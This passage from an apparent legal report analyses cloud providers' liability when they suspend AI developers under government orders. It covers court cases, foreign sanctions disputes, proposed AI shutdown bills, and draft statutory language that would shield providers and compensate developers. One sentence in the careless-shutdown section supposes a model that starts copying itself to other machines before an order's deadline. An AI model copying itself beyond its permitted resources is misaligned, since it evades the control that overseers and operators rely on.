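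If Amazon or another company had obeyed the post, it could plausibly have said that it believed itself bound. In August Judge Rita Lin held that the post was a final agency action with legal consequences, even though the government conceded that the ban on contractors' dealings had no statutory basis. She noted that a cabinet secretary had issued it in unqualified terms, and that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly refusing future contracts.

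That belief would have become harder to defend within a week, because the formal letter was much narrower and Amazon's main competitors had publicly explained why they could continue. A shut-off lasting until 4 March might seem a good-faith response to confusing instructions. If it continued to the end of March, after the government's concession and a preliminary injunction, it would look like Amazon's own decision.

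Amazon would also have had trouble showing that the post caused it to drop Anthropic. The post banned commercial activity with Anthropic only for companies that did business with the military. Amazon could have complied by giving up its Pentagon work, so a court might find that it had dropped Anthropic to keep a more valuable customer. The provider's best response is that an order can make performance impracticable even if it leaves an expensive alternative, but the cost would have to be extreme for this argument to succeed.

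### Where the litigation stands

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in its case over section 3252 on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it due process and misused the statute. Citing *Vullo*, she rejected the argument that speech connected with contract negotiations was unprotected. The court later issued a permanent injunction.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic in March under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law refers to manipulation by "any person" rather than an "adversary", and that the majority did not require malicious intent.

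The two courts also disagreed about causation. Judge Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism had led to the punishment, whereas the D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls the two findings inconsistent. A developer that argues with officials in private and criticises them in public could face the same uncertainty.

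On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

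Contractors' duties under the surviving designation are limited. Mondaq advises that they need not remove Anthropic's products unless a Pentagon contracting officer specifically directs them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that such a direction would apply to work performed under the government contract, though it is less clear whether it would cover administrative functions. A provider that stopped renting computers for Anthropic's ordinary commercial business could not easily attribute that decision to the designation.

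### When the provider gave the warning

A provider may lose its excuse if its own warning led to the order, as Amazon's reportedly did in June 2026. Under the official comment on section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller loses the excuse if it "causes or colludes in inducing" the government action. A court could apply the same idea to cloud services through the common-law rule on fault.

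An accurate warning should not count as fault merely because an order followed. The provider did not make the model dangerous, and the agency decided independently what to do. A court would take a different view if the provider had exaggerated the danger or drafted the order it wanted. It would also look closely at any financial motive. If the developer's lease had 30 months left at $50 million a month and market rents had risen to $60 million a month, the provider could gain $300 million by getting rid of the developer permanently.

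The provider would have some protection against a separate claim over the warning itself. Under a doctrine that began with *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), companies are generally not liable under antitrust law for asking the government to act, even against a competitor. Many courts apply the same principle to tort claims. The doctrine does not cover sham requests, and it would not necessarily preserve the contract excuse, so a provider that lobbied for an order may still have to pay the customer for cutting off service.

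If the provider learned about the danger by inspecting the developer's data, the developer may also claim that the inspection or the report broke the confidentiality terms of their contract. The provider would be safer if it reported facts, let the agency choose the response, and excluded staff who could profit from the machines freed by a shutdown.

### The TikTok letters

A provider might ask the government for a written promise that it will face no liability. Attorney General Pam Bondi gave technology companies such promises in 2025, though for continuing to serve a customer rather than cutting one off. From 19 January 2025, a federal law barred companies from distributing TikTok through an app store or hosting it in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per user, so with TikTok's reported 170 million American users, a company could in theory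 owe $850 billion.

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law two days before it took effect. On his first day in office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and later extended the pause several times. Apple and Google still did not return TikTok to their American app stores until 13 February, after they had received letters from the Justice Department. The department also sent letters to cloud and network companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Akamai. The letters became public in July 2025, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

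Bondi told the companies they had not violated the law and had incurred no liability. She reasoned that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the President's duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that Congress's law should not be read to limit those powers. She also said the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims the United States might have against the companies.

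The government can decide not to pursue its own penalties. Courts rarely review such decisions, and the Attorney General has broad power to settle the government's cases. But the law remains in force, and a later administration can change the policy. The government usually has five years to seek federal civil penalties, so a president taking office in January 2029 would have about a year to pursue violations from January 2025, and longer for later ones.

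Bondi presumably added the release to prevent this. The release is most convincing for past conduct, because settling past claims is an ordinary part of the Attorney General's job, though a later administration could still object that the companies had given nothing in return. The letters are weaker as permission for future violations. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the President's duty to execute the laws includes a power to forbid their execution. The TikTok law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days and on specified conditions.

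A defence based on fairness would serve the companies better. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company accused of illegally discharging waste should be allowed to show that the responsible agency had misled it about the law. A judge would be reluctant to impose enormous penalties on companies that had followed the Attorney General's written advice. A later administration could reply that experienced lawyers should have recognised the advice as wrong. No court has decided whether the letters are binding.

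### Why a promise does not stop the developer

The Attorney General can give up the government's claims but not a developer's claim for breach of contract, which belongs to the developer. If she wrote to a provider that it had "incurred no liability" by suspending the cluster in the running example, the developer could still sue for the $130 million in fees and lost computation. The President did suspend private claims in *Dames & Moore*, but that suspension, unlike a letter about a domestic lease, came with a substitute tribunal and a long history of acceptance by Congress.

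The letter might still be useful as evidence that the provider acted in good faith or that officials wanted the shut-off. It might also hurt the provider by showing that it doubted the request was legal and asked for protection before acting.

If an agency orders a provider to stop serving a developer but promises not to punish it for continuing, the developer can argue that nothing prevents the provider from performing the contract. The provider has the better argument if the underlying law clearly forbids the service, because a contract should not force it to break the law and rely on an official's promise. Its argument is weaker if the agency has formally suspended or narrowed the order, because it then no longer has a legal duty to stop. Before refusing to restore service, the provider should find out whether the agency has changed the order or only promised not to enforce it.

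## Claims in foreign courts

A foreign court does not have to apply an American liability shield, so a developer that would lose at home may sue abroad, especially where the provider has data centres or bank accounts that a court could seize. The developer's chances depend on which company signed the contract, which law and court the contract names, and how the foreign court treats another country's orders.

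### When a foreign court respects the order

Large providers often contract through regional subsidiaries. Amazon's European cloud customers, for example, normally sign with a Luxembourg company under Luxembourg law. An American order addressed to the parent may not bind that subsidiary. If the parent simply tells the subsidiary to disconnect a customer, the subsidiary will have trouble showing that a government compelled it.

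If English law governs the lease in the running example and the developer sues in London, the court would ask whether English law excuses the provider. It would not apply section 707 or IEEPA's discharge, because neither is part of the law the parties chose. Under *Ralli Brothers v. Compañia Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), English courts do not enforce a duty to do something illegal in the country where it must be done. That rule should usually protect the provider if the cluster is in Texas, but not if it is in Sweden.

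In *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust* (1987), an English court ordered an American bank to pay a Libyan bank about $292 million despite a US freeze on Libyan assets. President Reagan had imposed the freeze under IEEPA, and it covered deposits at American banks' foreign branches. The court held that English law governed the Libyan bank's London account and that Bankers Trust could pay in London without doing anything illegal there.

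Courts in the European Union follow Article 9 of the Rome I Regulation, which Britain has also kept. It covers "overriding mandatory provisions", rules that a country considers so important to its public interests that they apply whatever law the contract names. A court may always apply its own country's overriding rules. If such rules in the country where the contract has to be performed make performance unlawful, the court may also give effect to them after considering their purpose and the consequences.

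The EU Court of Justice read this narrowly in *Nikiforidis* (2016). A court cannot directly apply the mandatory rules of any other country, but it may consider them as facts if the law governing the contract allows this. If the only engineers able to run a cluster in Frankfurt were in Seattle, a German judge could therefore accept that an American order had made it impossible to run.

American courts are more lenient toward companies that obey foreign governments. The Restatement's excuse also covers foreign orders, and some courts accept compulsion by a foreign government as a defence in antitrust cases. Other countries have no duty to reciprocate. A provider is usually safer abroad with a contract clause that lets it suspend service on any government's order, because a court that enforces the contract will normally enforce that clause.

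### Bank Melli and the EU blocking statute

A blocking statute forbids companies from obeying certain foreign laws. Article 5 of the EU's version, Regulation 2271/96, protects European companies against the foreign laws listed in the regulation's annex (Elvinger Hoss, *Foreign sanctions*, 2022). These are all American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran.

In 2018, after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, Telekom Deutschland terminated the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank whose Hamburg branch could not do business without them. Telekom's parent company did significant business in the United States and risked sanctions itself, though no American official had ordered the termination. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep serving the bank until the contractual notice periods ended. On appeal, the main question was whether a company could avoid the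 EU blocking statute by giving ordinary notice without stating a reason, according to Noerr's *EU Blocking Regulation vs US secondary sanctions*.

The EU Court of Justice decided in December 2021 that a customer can, under certain conditions, use the statute to have a termination cancelled, Agence Europe's *EU blocking statute can be invoked in civil proceedings* reported. A company does not normally have to explain why it ended a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it was following a listed American law, it must prove that it had another reason. The national court must also consider whether cancelling the termination would impose a disproportionate cost on the company, and whether the company had asked the European Commission for permission to comply. Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20* reports that the Hamburg judges doubted such permission would help,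 because a risk of economic loss alone was not enough to obtain it.

A suspended AI developer cannot use the statute today unless the order is based on one of the laws listed in its annex. The Commission could add American export-control rules to the annex. A provider's European subsidiary would then break European law by obeying an order that its parent had to obey.

### Microsoft in Amsterdam and Delhi

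The United States sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank in April 2022 over its Russian ownership. Global Trade Review's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that Microsoft cut off the bank's e-mail and Amazon gave notice that it would take a similar step. The bank was solvent, but on 22 April a Dutch court put bankruptcy trustees in charge of it, and they then needed its files.

The trustees sued Microsoft for full access within 24 hours and a ban on deleting any data. Dutch bankruptcy law gave them a strong basis. According to the Dutch law firm VBK, anyone holding a bankrupt company's records, including records in the cloud, must give them to the trustees and cannot keep them as security for unpaid bills. The trustees also argued that Microsoft had cut the bank off too early, because Microsoft had a month from 6 April to wind down the service. On 3 May the Amsterdam court ordered Microsoft to provide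 the data or face penalties of up to €100 million, the trade magazine Computable reported. Two days later the two sides were close to a deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022).

The court did not make Microsoft pay for the bank's collapse. The case supports a developer's claim to get its checkpoints back more than a claim for lost revenue. A developer that is still solvent would also need a different legal basis.

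Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, went to court while still operating. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended services to the company. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data despite fully paid licences, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported. Nayara asked the court for interim relief against Microsoft's Indian company under India's arbitration law. An Indian judge could hear the request despite the EU's no-claims clause.

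The judge issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Two days later, Microsoft had restored the services and Nayara withdrew its case. The judge only allowed Nayara to withdraw and to sue again if necessary, according to the passage quoted in Yadav's *Nayara drops lawsuit as Microsoft restores access* (2025). Nayara nevertheless said the petition had ended in its favour, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). No court decided whether European sanctions excused a breach in India. The dispute still suggests that an urgent application can put a lot of pressure on a provider with staff and customers in the country.

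### The Russian judgments against Google

Between August 2020 and March 2022, Google closed the Google and YouTube accounts of three Russian media companies because of international sanctions. Its contracts specified English law and the English courts, according to Dorsey's *Google LLC v NAO Tsargrad Media [2025] EWHC 94* (2025). The YouTube terms let Google suspend accounts to comply with its legal obligations, according to King's College London's *English High Court restrains enforcement of a 1.85 octillion Russian judgment*.

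None of this helped Google in Moscow, because Russia had given its commercial courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes involving sanctioned Russian companies, whatever the contract said. Candey's *Anti-Enforcement Injunctions* describes how, between April 2021 and October 2022, those courts ordered Google to restore the accounts or pay escalating penalties to the media companies. Some of the penalties doubled every week, a rate at which 100,000 roubles a day becomes about 450 quintillion a day after a year. Reuters' *Google wins UK injunction over YouTube block on Russian broadcasters* (2025) cites an estimate by Google's Russian liquidator that some of the fines had reached 20 trillion times the world's annual output.

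The media companies then tried to collect. In Russia they pursued Google's local subsidiary, although it was not a party to the contracts, according to Jenner & Block's *The Unintended Consequence of Russian Sanctions*. In January 2025 the English High Court permanently forbade them to enforce the judgments outside Russia, because they had broken their agreement to bring disputes in England.

A provider can get part of a liability shield's protection by requiring customers to sue in a court that accepts compliance with a government order as a defense. If a customer sues in Russia instead, an English injunction enforcing that requirement does not cancel a Russian judgment or protect assets in Russia. The injunction is most useful against claimants who have something to lose in England or in a country that respects English orders.

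### China's right to sue

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is the reverse of a liability shield, because it can make a defendant liable for obeying its own government. Article 12 forbids anyone to implement, or help implement, "discriminatory restrictive measures" taken by foreign states against Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed can sue in a Chinese court for damages and an order to stop. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) describes three cases, none involving a cloud service.

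| Case | Foreign measure | Claim | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese engineering company against its foreign customer, Nanjing | US sanctions on the engineering company | Unpaid balance of $11.86 million, plus other losses | Settled |
| HY Energy against Citibank and JPMorgan, Shanghai and Beijing | US sanctions on the company HY Energy was paying | About $40 million in frozen payments, plus interest | Pending |
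| Wingtech against the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, Guangdong | A Dutch minister's order and Dutch court measures | 8 billion yuan (about $1.18 billion) and an end to the measures, or control of subsidiaries | Pending |

In the Nanjing case, the court seized the customer's ship before the claimant filed suit, then accepted the suit despite an arbitration clause. To free the ship, the customer deposited $14 million with the court, according to Zhong Lun's *A Preliminary Study of Dispute Resolution Practice under China’s Anti-Sanctions Legal Framework*. The customer obtained a US Treasury licence to pay, and the case settled 39 days after it began. Morrison Foerster's *Enforcement of China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law Strengthens Through Private Cause of Action* notes that China's highest court later listed the case as persuasive authority for other courts.

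Cloud providers could soon face similar claims. A Chinese customer that loses its cluster because of the Commerce Department's remote-access rule could sue under Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. China's commerce ministry has already applied the law to American guidance on Huawei's AI chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*. New regulations in April 2026 added anti-enforcement injunctions and a "malicious entity list", according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026).

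The risk depends largely on the provider's assets and business in China. A provider with neither can often ignore a Chinese judgment, but one whose group sells software or buys components there may have to settle.

### Promises to contest an order

On 30 April 2025, Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure", including in court. If Microsoft lost, European partners could use code stored in Switzerland to keep services running, Fortune reported.

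That September Microsoft added the commitment to its data protection addendum as Appendix D, so covered customers can now enforce it as a contract term. According to Microsoft, the appendix covers national, federal and regional government customers in the EU and several other European countries, as well as the European Commission. Microsoft's *One year on* (2026) also describes the binding commitment as made to governments and the Commission. A private AI developer would therefore have to negotiate its own commitment.

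Microsoft already had a narrower duty to contest orders to disclose data. *Zwischen Cloud und Kontrolle* (Hessel, Ziegler-Kiefer and Schneider, 2025) explains that the company must use the lawful means available if an order is defective under the requesting country's law or conflicts with European law. Amazon has responded to the same European worries by building a separately governed European cloud, which could make an American order harder to carry out but does not commit Amazon to contesting one.

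Microsoft's promise also seems to leave out the International Criminal Court, the customer whose case caused the most alarm. The court is an international organisation, and Microsoft's list of covered customers does not mention such bodies. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the e-mail address of the court's chief prosecutor, whom the United States had sanctioned. Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade* reports that Microsoft confirmed a sanctioned official had been disconnected but did not say whether only a private account was involved.

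If the developer in the running example had negotiated the same promise, and the provider obeyed the suspension order within an hour, the provider would not necessarily be in breach. Microsoft's published description creates a duty to contest the order but does not mention keeping the service on in the meantime. A provider that switched off the cluster and went to court the next morning would probably have kept the promise. It would be in breach if it never went to court, or if it waited until the two months were nearly over.

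Timing matters more if the order gives the provider 24 hours, because the developer could argue that "promptly" required an emergency application to a judge during that day, before the unsaved work was lost. A developer that wants this protection should ask for a clause requiring the provider to seek a stay before the deadline and, if the law allows, to leave the cluster on until then.

A domestic shield might not cover a provider's failure to contest an order. Section 707 and IEEPA's discharge protect compliance, and an order to stop serving a customer does not forbid the provider from challenging it. The developer would still have to prove what a challenge would have achieved. Suppose a prompt application had a 40% chance of restoring service after ten days, and the developer had to keep paying its fees. If the remaining 50 days of computing were worth about $83 million, the lost chance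 was worth about $33 million. English courts can award damages for a lost chance, but New York courts usually require firmer proof that the loss would have been avoided.

### What a legislature can do, and what needs a treaty

Congress can stop a developer from using American courts to collect a foreign judgment. State law usually governs whether courts recognise such judgments, and many states follow a uniform act that makes recognition the normal result. In 2010 Congress barred American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that do not meet American free-speech standards. A similar rule could cover judgments that penalise a provider for obeying a suspension order. Article 4 of the EU blocking statute similarly bars recognition of foreign decisions that enforce the laws the statute lists, as Willkie's *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute*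 (2022) explains.

A bar on enforcement protects only the provider's assets at home. If a foreign court awards the developer $130 million and the provider has $90 million of assets in that country, the developer can collect $90 million there. The American rule stops the developer from collecting the other $40 million in the United States, but the developer may look for assets in a third country.

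Congress could let the provider sue the developer in US courts to recover what it paid abroad. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 gives companies a similar but limited right against foreign awards of multiple damages. The remedy works only if the developer has American assets. Otherwise the provider needs an indemnity from the US government, which would repay the $90 million without a foreign court's cooperation.

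Only an international agreement could oblige other countries' courts to reject the developer's claim in the first place. There are precedents. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, members' courts must refuse to enforce certain currency contracts that violate another member's exchange controls. In 1991 the UN Security Council required all states to ensure that Iraq could not bring claims over contracts disrupted by the sanctions against it.

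A treaty on AI suspension orders could require each member's courts to excuse a provider for complying with another member's order. Governments would probably accept this only if they agreed on which orders qualified and the developer could seek compensation from the issuing country. If Russia and China did not join, providers would still be exposed to claims in the two countries whose laws are most hostile to compliance.

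## What a halt statute would need to say

Congress did not write any of its existing liability shields for an order to stop serving a domestic AI developer, and each one leaves a gap. The table applies the same tests to these shields, two common-law rules, and the main British and European provisions.

| Shield | Covers stopping service | Covers a domestic customer | Survives an invalid order | Claims it defeats | Bars injunctions | Pays anyone |
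|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if issued under the Act | Contract and penalties; tort disputed | No | No |
| IEEPA | Yes | Only with a foreign interest in the property | Probably, for good-faith reliance | Contract, tort and penalties | Not expressly | No |
| Surveillance immunities | No | Yes | Yes, with the right document | Suits over helping the government | Yes | The company, under section 702 |
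| Gambling-line statute, 18 U.S.C. 1084(d) | Yes, for common carriers | Yes | Probably | Contract, tort and penalties | No | No |
| Communications Act, section 606 | No, only giving others priority | Yes | Not stated | Liability for giving priority | No | The facility's owner |
| Common-law excuse for obeying orders | Yes | Yes | Yes, in good faith | Contract | In effect, while the excuse lasts | No |
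| *Yearsley* | Uncertain | Yes | No | Tort | No | No, but leaves a takings claim |
| UK 2018 Act, section 44 | Yes | In principle | Probably, for reasonable belief | Civil claims | Unclear | No |
| EU Regulation 833/2014, Article 11 | Yes | No, mainly Russian claimants | Not stated | Contract claims | Largely | No, and it forbids payment |

The gambling statute is the most suitable model because it protects the carrier but also gives the customer notice and a way to have service restored. None of these statutes compensates customers who lose service.

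### What legislators have proposed

Heim and colleagues suggested that providers could refuse to run unlicensed models and disable a model that spread like a computer worm. They compared providers to airlines, which must deny boarding to some passengers. Legislators have been more willing to create such duties than to protect the companies that carry them out.

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any computing resources a customer was using to train or run a covered model. The bill would not have protected operators from the customer's claims. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

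The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud providers in January 2024. According to the law firm WSGR, the department could also have banned or restricted the accounts of foreigners who used American cloud services for cyberattacks, and violators faced up to 20 years in prison. The rule rested on IEEPA, so a provider that closed an account when told to could probably have claimed IEEPA's protections. This power did not cover American developers' accounts. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) still described the rule as a draft and noted that the Trump administration had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

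Two House bills of July 2026 would authorise a halt, but neither protects the cloud provider. The Homeland Security bill (*AI Kill Switch Act*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would allow a shutdown order only after an incident such as a loss of control. The order would go to a company that operates the model or a system containing it, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This probably doesn't cover a company that only rents out machines, but it could cover a cloud company that sells a developer's models through its own service, exposing that company to penalties of up to $20 million a day.

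The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would reach providers more directly. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension order would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. That would probably include a provider that kept the cluster running. Defying the order for two months could cost the provider $600 million, which is more than the $530 million dispute in the running example.

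The FRONTIER Act could leave providers with less protection than they have now. It would become the only law under which officials could restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the Act. The Defense Production Act and IEEPA could no longer support such an order, so the provider could not rely on their liability shields. The bill also preserves generally applicable state laws, which would include the contract law behind the developer's claim.

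Other proposals would affect providers in different ways:

- Senator John Kennedy's bill would require developers to install an emergency shutdown mechanism. The Senate blocked his attempt to speed it up in September, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*.
- Bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Without a shield in the bills, a provider would have to rely on its contract or the common-law excuse.
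- The moratorium in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) covers building and upgrading data centres. It would not stop a running cluster, but a provider might be unable to deliver one it had promised and not yet built.
- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to advanced models but would not compel companies to fix what the tests found, King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. It therefore creates little need for a shield.

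Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before newly elected members arrived in January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of new laws uncertain. Sponsors who rewrite their bills could add a shield such as the one drafted below.

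### The order and who signs it

The statute would need to require the Secretary, or a Senate-confirmed deputy, to sign the order and serve it on the provider and the developer. The order would need to name the workloads to stop, the legal basis, the deadline, the treatment of stored data and the expiry date. A provider that obeys an order valid on its face would keep its protection from liability even if a court later strikes the order down.

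Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect when the department serves it on the developer. A provider could become bound by learning of the order from the news, without knowing which of its machines the order covers. Serving the order on both the provider and the developer avoids this and gives the developer the document it needs to go to court.

Requiring a senior signature makes misuse less likely but delays the order. Congress could let the official give the order by phone and confirm it in writing within twelve hours. Because the caller's voice could be faked, the provider should have to call back on a number registered in advance.

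If the statute protects a provider that obeys any order that looks valid, the provider escapes liability even when the agency had no power to act. The developer then needs a remedy against someone else.

### Protected acts and protected people

> The protection covers stopping the named service, preserving data as the order directs, and taking up to 72 hours to restore service after the order ends. It extends to affiliates, subcontractors, resellers and data-centre landlords for any step that compliance requires.

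The AI Kill Switch Act would make the company under the order preserve the model's weights and activity records. If a provider stores them, it may have to refuse the developer's request to delete them, and it needs protection from liability for refusing. The order should normally let the developer take its own copy, because otherwise the developer loses the use of its work on other machines too.

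The 72 hours would cost the developer up to $5 million at the lease price. Congress could require "prompt" restoration instead, which might save the developer a day or two but would leave a court to decide what counts as prompt.

Subcontractors and landlords need protection too, because a developer that cannot sue the provider will look for the least protected company in the chain to sue. A landlord that had to cut power to one hall would be protected, for example, but not if it used the order as an excuse to evict the provider for a better-paying tenant, because compliance does not require an eviction.

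The clause does not cover the provider's lenders. A suspension might put the provider in default on the loans it used to buy the machines. Congress could forbid lenders from declaring a default while an order lasts, but lenders would probably then charge more for future loans.

### Harm to other tenants

> The protection covers losses to other customers only for as long as the provider could not reasonably have kept serving them.

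TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that businesses keep a second model ready in case the government shuts down the one they use. The cloud provider's other tenants would find it harder to prepare, since they may not know whose workload shares their network.

Suppose a provider could reconnect two tenants after three days but takes ten, and each tenant loses $1 million a day while disconnected. The clause protects the provider from liability for $6 million of the loss and leaves it liable for the other $14 million. Complete immunity would avoid arguments about how long reconnection should have taken, but it would also remove the provider's financial reason to hurry.

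### State law, contracts and arbitration

> The protection applies in every court and arbitration, whatever state law or the contract provides. The parties may still agree on backups, notice or a duty to contest orders.

IEEPA protects people "in any court", which may not include arbitration. AWS's standard terms send American customers to arbitration. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that, under the Federal Arbitration Act, courts cannot set aside an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. A provider could therefore lose its shield because of an arbitrator's legal error and have no way to appeal.

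Overriding contracts hurts a developer that paid extra for a promise of uninterrupted service. Congress could exempt existing leases, which would also reduce the constitutional risk. But many leases run for several years, so the providers would remain unprotected for years after the law took effect.

### Careless shutdowns

> A provider that follows the order's timetable and data instructions is not liable for the result, but one that departs from them without good reason is liable for the extra loss.

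If the statute denied immunity for every negligent shutdown, nearly every order could lead to a lawsuit over whether the provider's engineers had taken enough care. Denying it only for wilful misconduct would protect providers too much, because one that cut the power long before the deadline could owe nothing for the $30 million of lost computation.

The judge could compare the provider's conduct with a definite timetable. "Good reason" would cover an emergency, such as a model that starts copying itself to other machines before the deadline. The drawback is that the agency's staff would have to write workable technical instructions under pressure. An order under the FRONTIER Act would already have to include a timeline for compliance.

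### Time limits and the route to court

> The order expires on the date printed on it, no more than 30 days after it begins, unless a judge extends it. A federal court hears the developer's challenge within 72 hours. The order stays in force until the judge changes it.

If the order states an expiry date, the provider knows when its protection from liability ends. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on orders. The company under the order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. If the order went to a cloud company that resold the model, the developer would have no express right to seek reconsideration or review.

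The FRONTIER Act limits how long orders last but delays the developer's access to court. A provisional order can last 45 days, during which a developer can get a hearing from the department but can go to court only with a constitutional claim. The department may then issue a renewable 90-day final order. A court can review the provisional order only after the department issues a final one. If the department let the provisional order lapse, the developer could lose $75 million of machine time without a judge deciding whether the department had met the Act's conditions.

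At a hearing within 72 hours, a judge would have to assess a technical danger from incomplete evidence. Keeping the order in force in the meantime reduces the risk of releasing a dangerous model, though a developer with a good case loses about $1.7 million of machine time a day. The judge could examine secret evidence in private, as the surveillance court does.

### Three ways to move the claim to the government

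A liability shield exempts a party from paying damages. A statute can also compensate the person whose claim the shield bars, as three American laws do.

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the modern version of the patent statute cited in *Yearsley*, a patent owner must sue the United States instead of the contractor, in the Court of Federal Claims, if the government authorised or consented to the contractor's use of the invention. A similar clause would let a developer recover without proving a taking, so *Omnia* would no longer bar its claim. However, the owner must litigate before it receives anything, which takes time, and the court usually awards a reasonable royalty instead of lost profits.

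The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 protects companies and health workers who supply vaccines and other treatments in a declared emergency. Injured people can sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, in a federal court in Washington. Other injured people can apply to a government fund, which can pay medical costs, part of their lost earnings and death benefits. The fund has paid very few of the thousands of people who applied over COVID-19 treatments, and no court can review its decisions. A developer should not accept this model without a fixed formula for payment and a right of appeal.

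The FRONTIER Act seems to draw on the PREP Act. The bill protects the independent organisations that would audit developers, and its rules for suing them over wilful misconduct use nearly the same words as the PREP Act's. For example, the claimant cannot demand internal documents until the judge has had a chance to dismiss the case. The bill could have given the same protection to a complying cloud provider.

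Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear reactor operator buys insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute up to a set amount. The coverage also extends to suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault. If ten AI companies each promised up to $15 million, they could cover $150 million of losses from a suspension. That would protect taxpayers, but it would also make the industry pay for the government's mistakes, so the model suits damage done by a dangerous AI system better than losses caused by an order.

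The patent model is the best starting point, with faster payment for the provider:

> The developer owes no fees while the order lasts. The government pays those fees to the provider each month, less what the provider saves. If a danger from the developer's model proves to have justified the order, the government recovers those payments from the developer. If a court sets the order aside or the agency finds no such danger, the government also pays the developer's cost of repeating lost work. The developer has no other claim over compliance with the order.

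Monthly payment lets the provider keep up with its loan payments, and the government bears the risk that the developer goes bankrupt. Because of the Anti-Deficiency Act, Congress would have to appropriate the money in the statute. The statute should also exempt these claims from 28 U.S.C. 1500, so that a developer can challenge the order and seek compensation at the same time. Foreign courts could ignore the last sentence of the clause, so the government would need to reimburse the provider for foreign judgments as well.

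### Who would still resist an unlawful order

A provider that can't be sued and still gets paid has no financial reason to question an order. Critics of immunity for telephone companies made the same point. But at least one company, Qwest, refused to give the NSA its customers' call records after 2001 because it doubted that the request was legal, according to its former chief executive's lawyer.

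However, keeping providers liable would do little to make them resist a formal suspension order. In the running example, a provider that refused for two months would risk a $600 million penalty under the FRONTIER Act, and its managers could go to prison. Obeying would break its contract with the developer, but that would cost it at most $130 million unless a court lifted the limits on damages. The provider would therefore obey and then compensate the developer for the government's mistake.

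If the shield protects only providers that hold a signed certificate, liability can still discourage them from acting on anything less, such as a phone call or a social media post. But a certificate proves only that an official was willing to sign it, and the facts in it may be false. Criminal penalties for knowingly signing a false certificate would reduce that risk a little.

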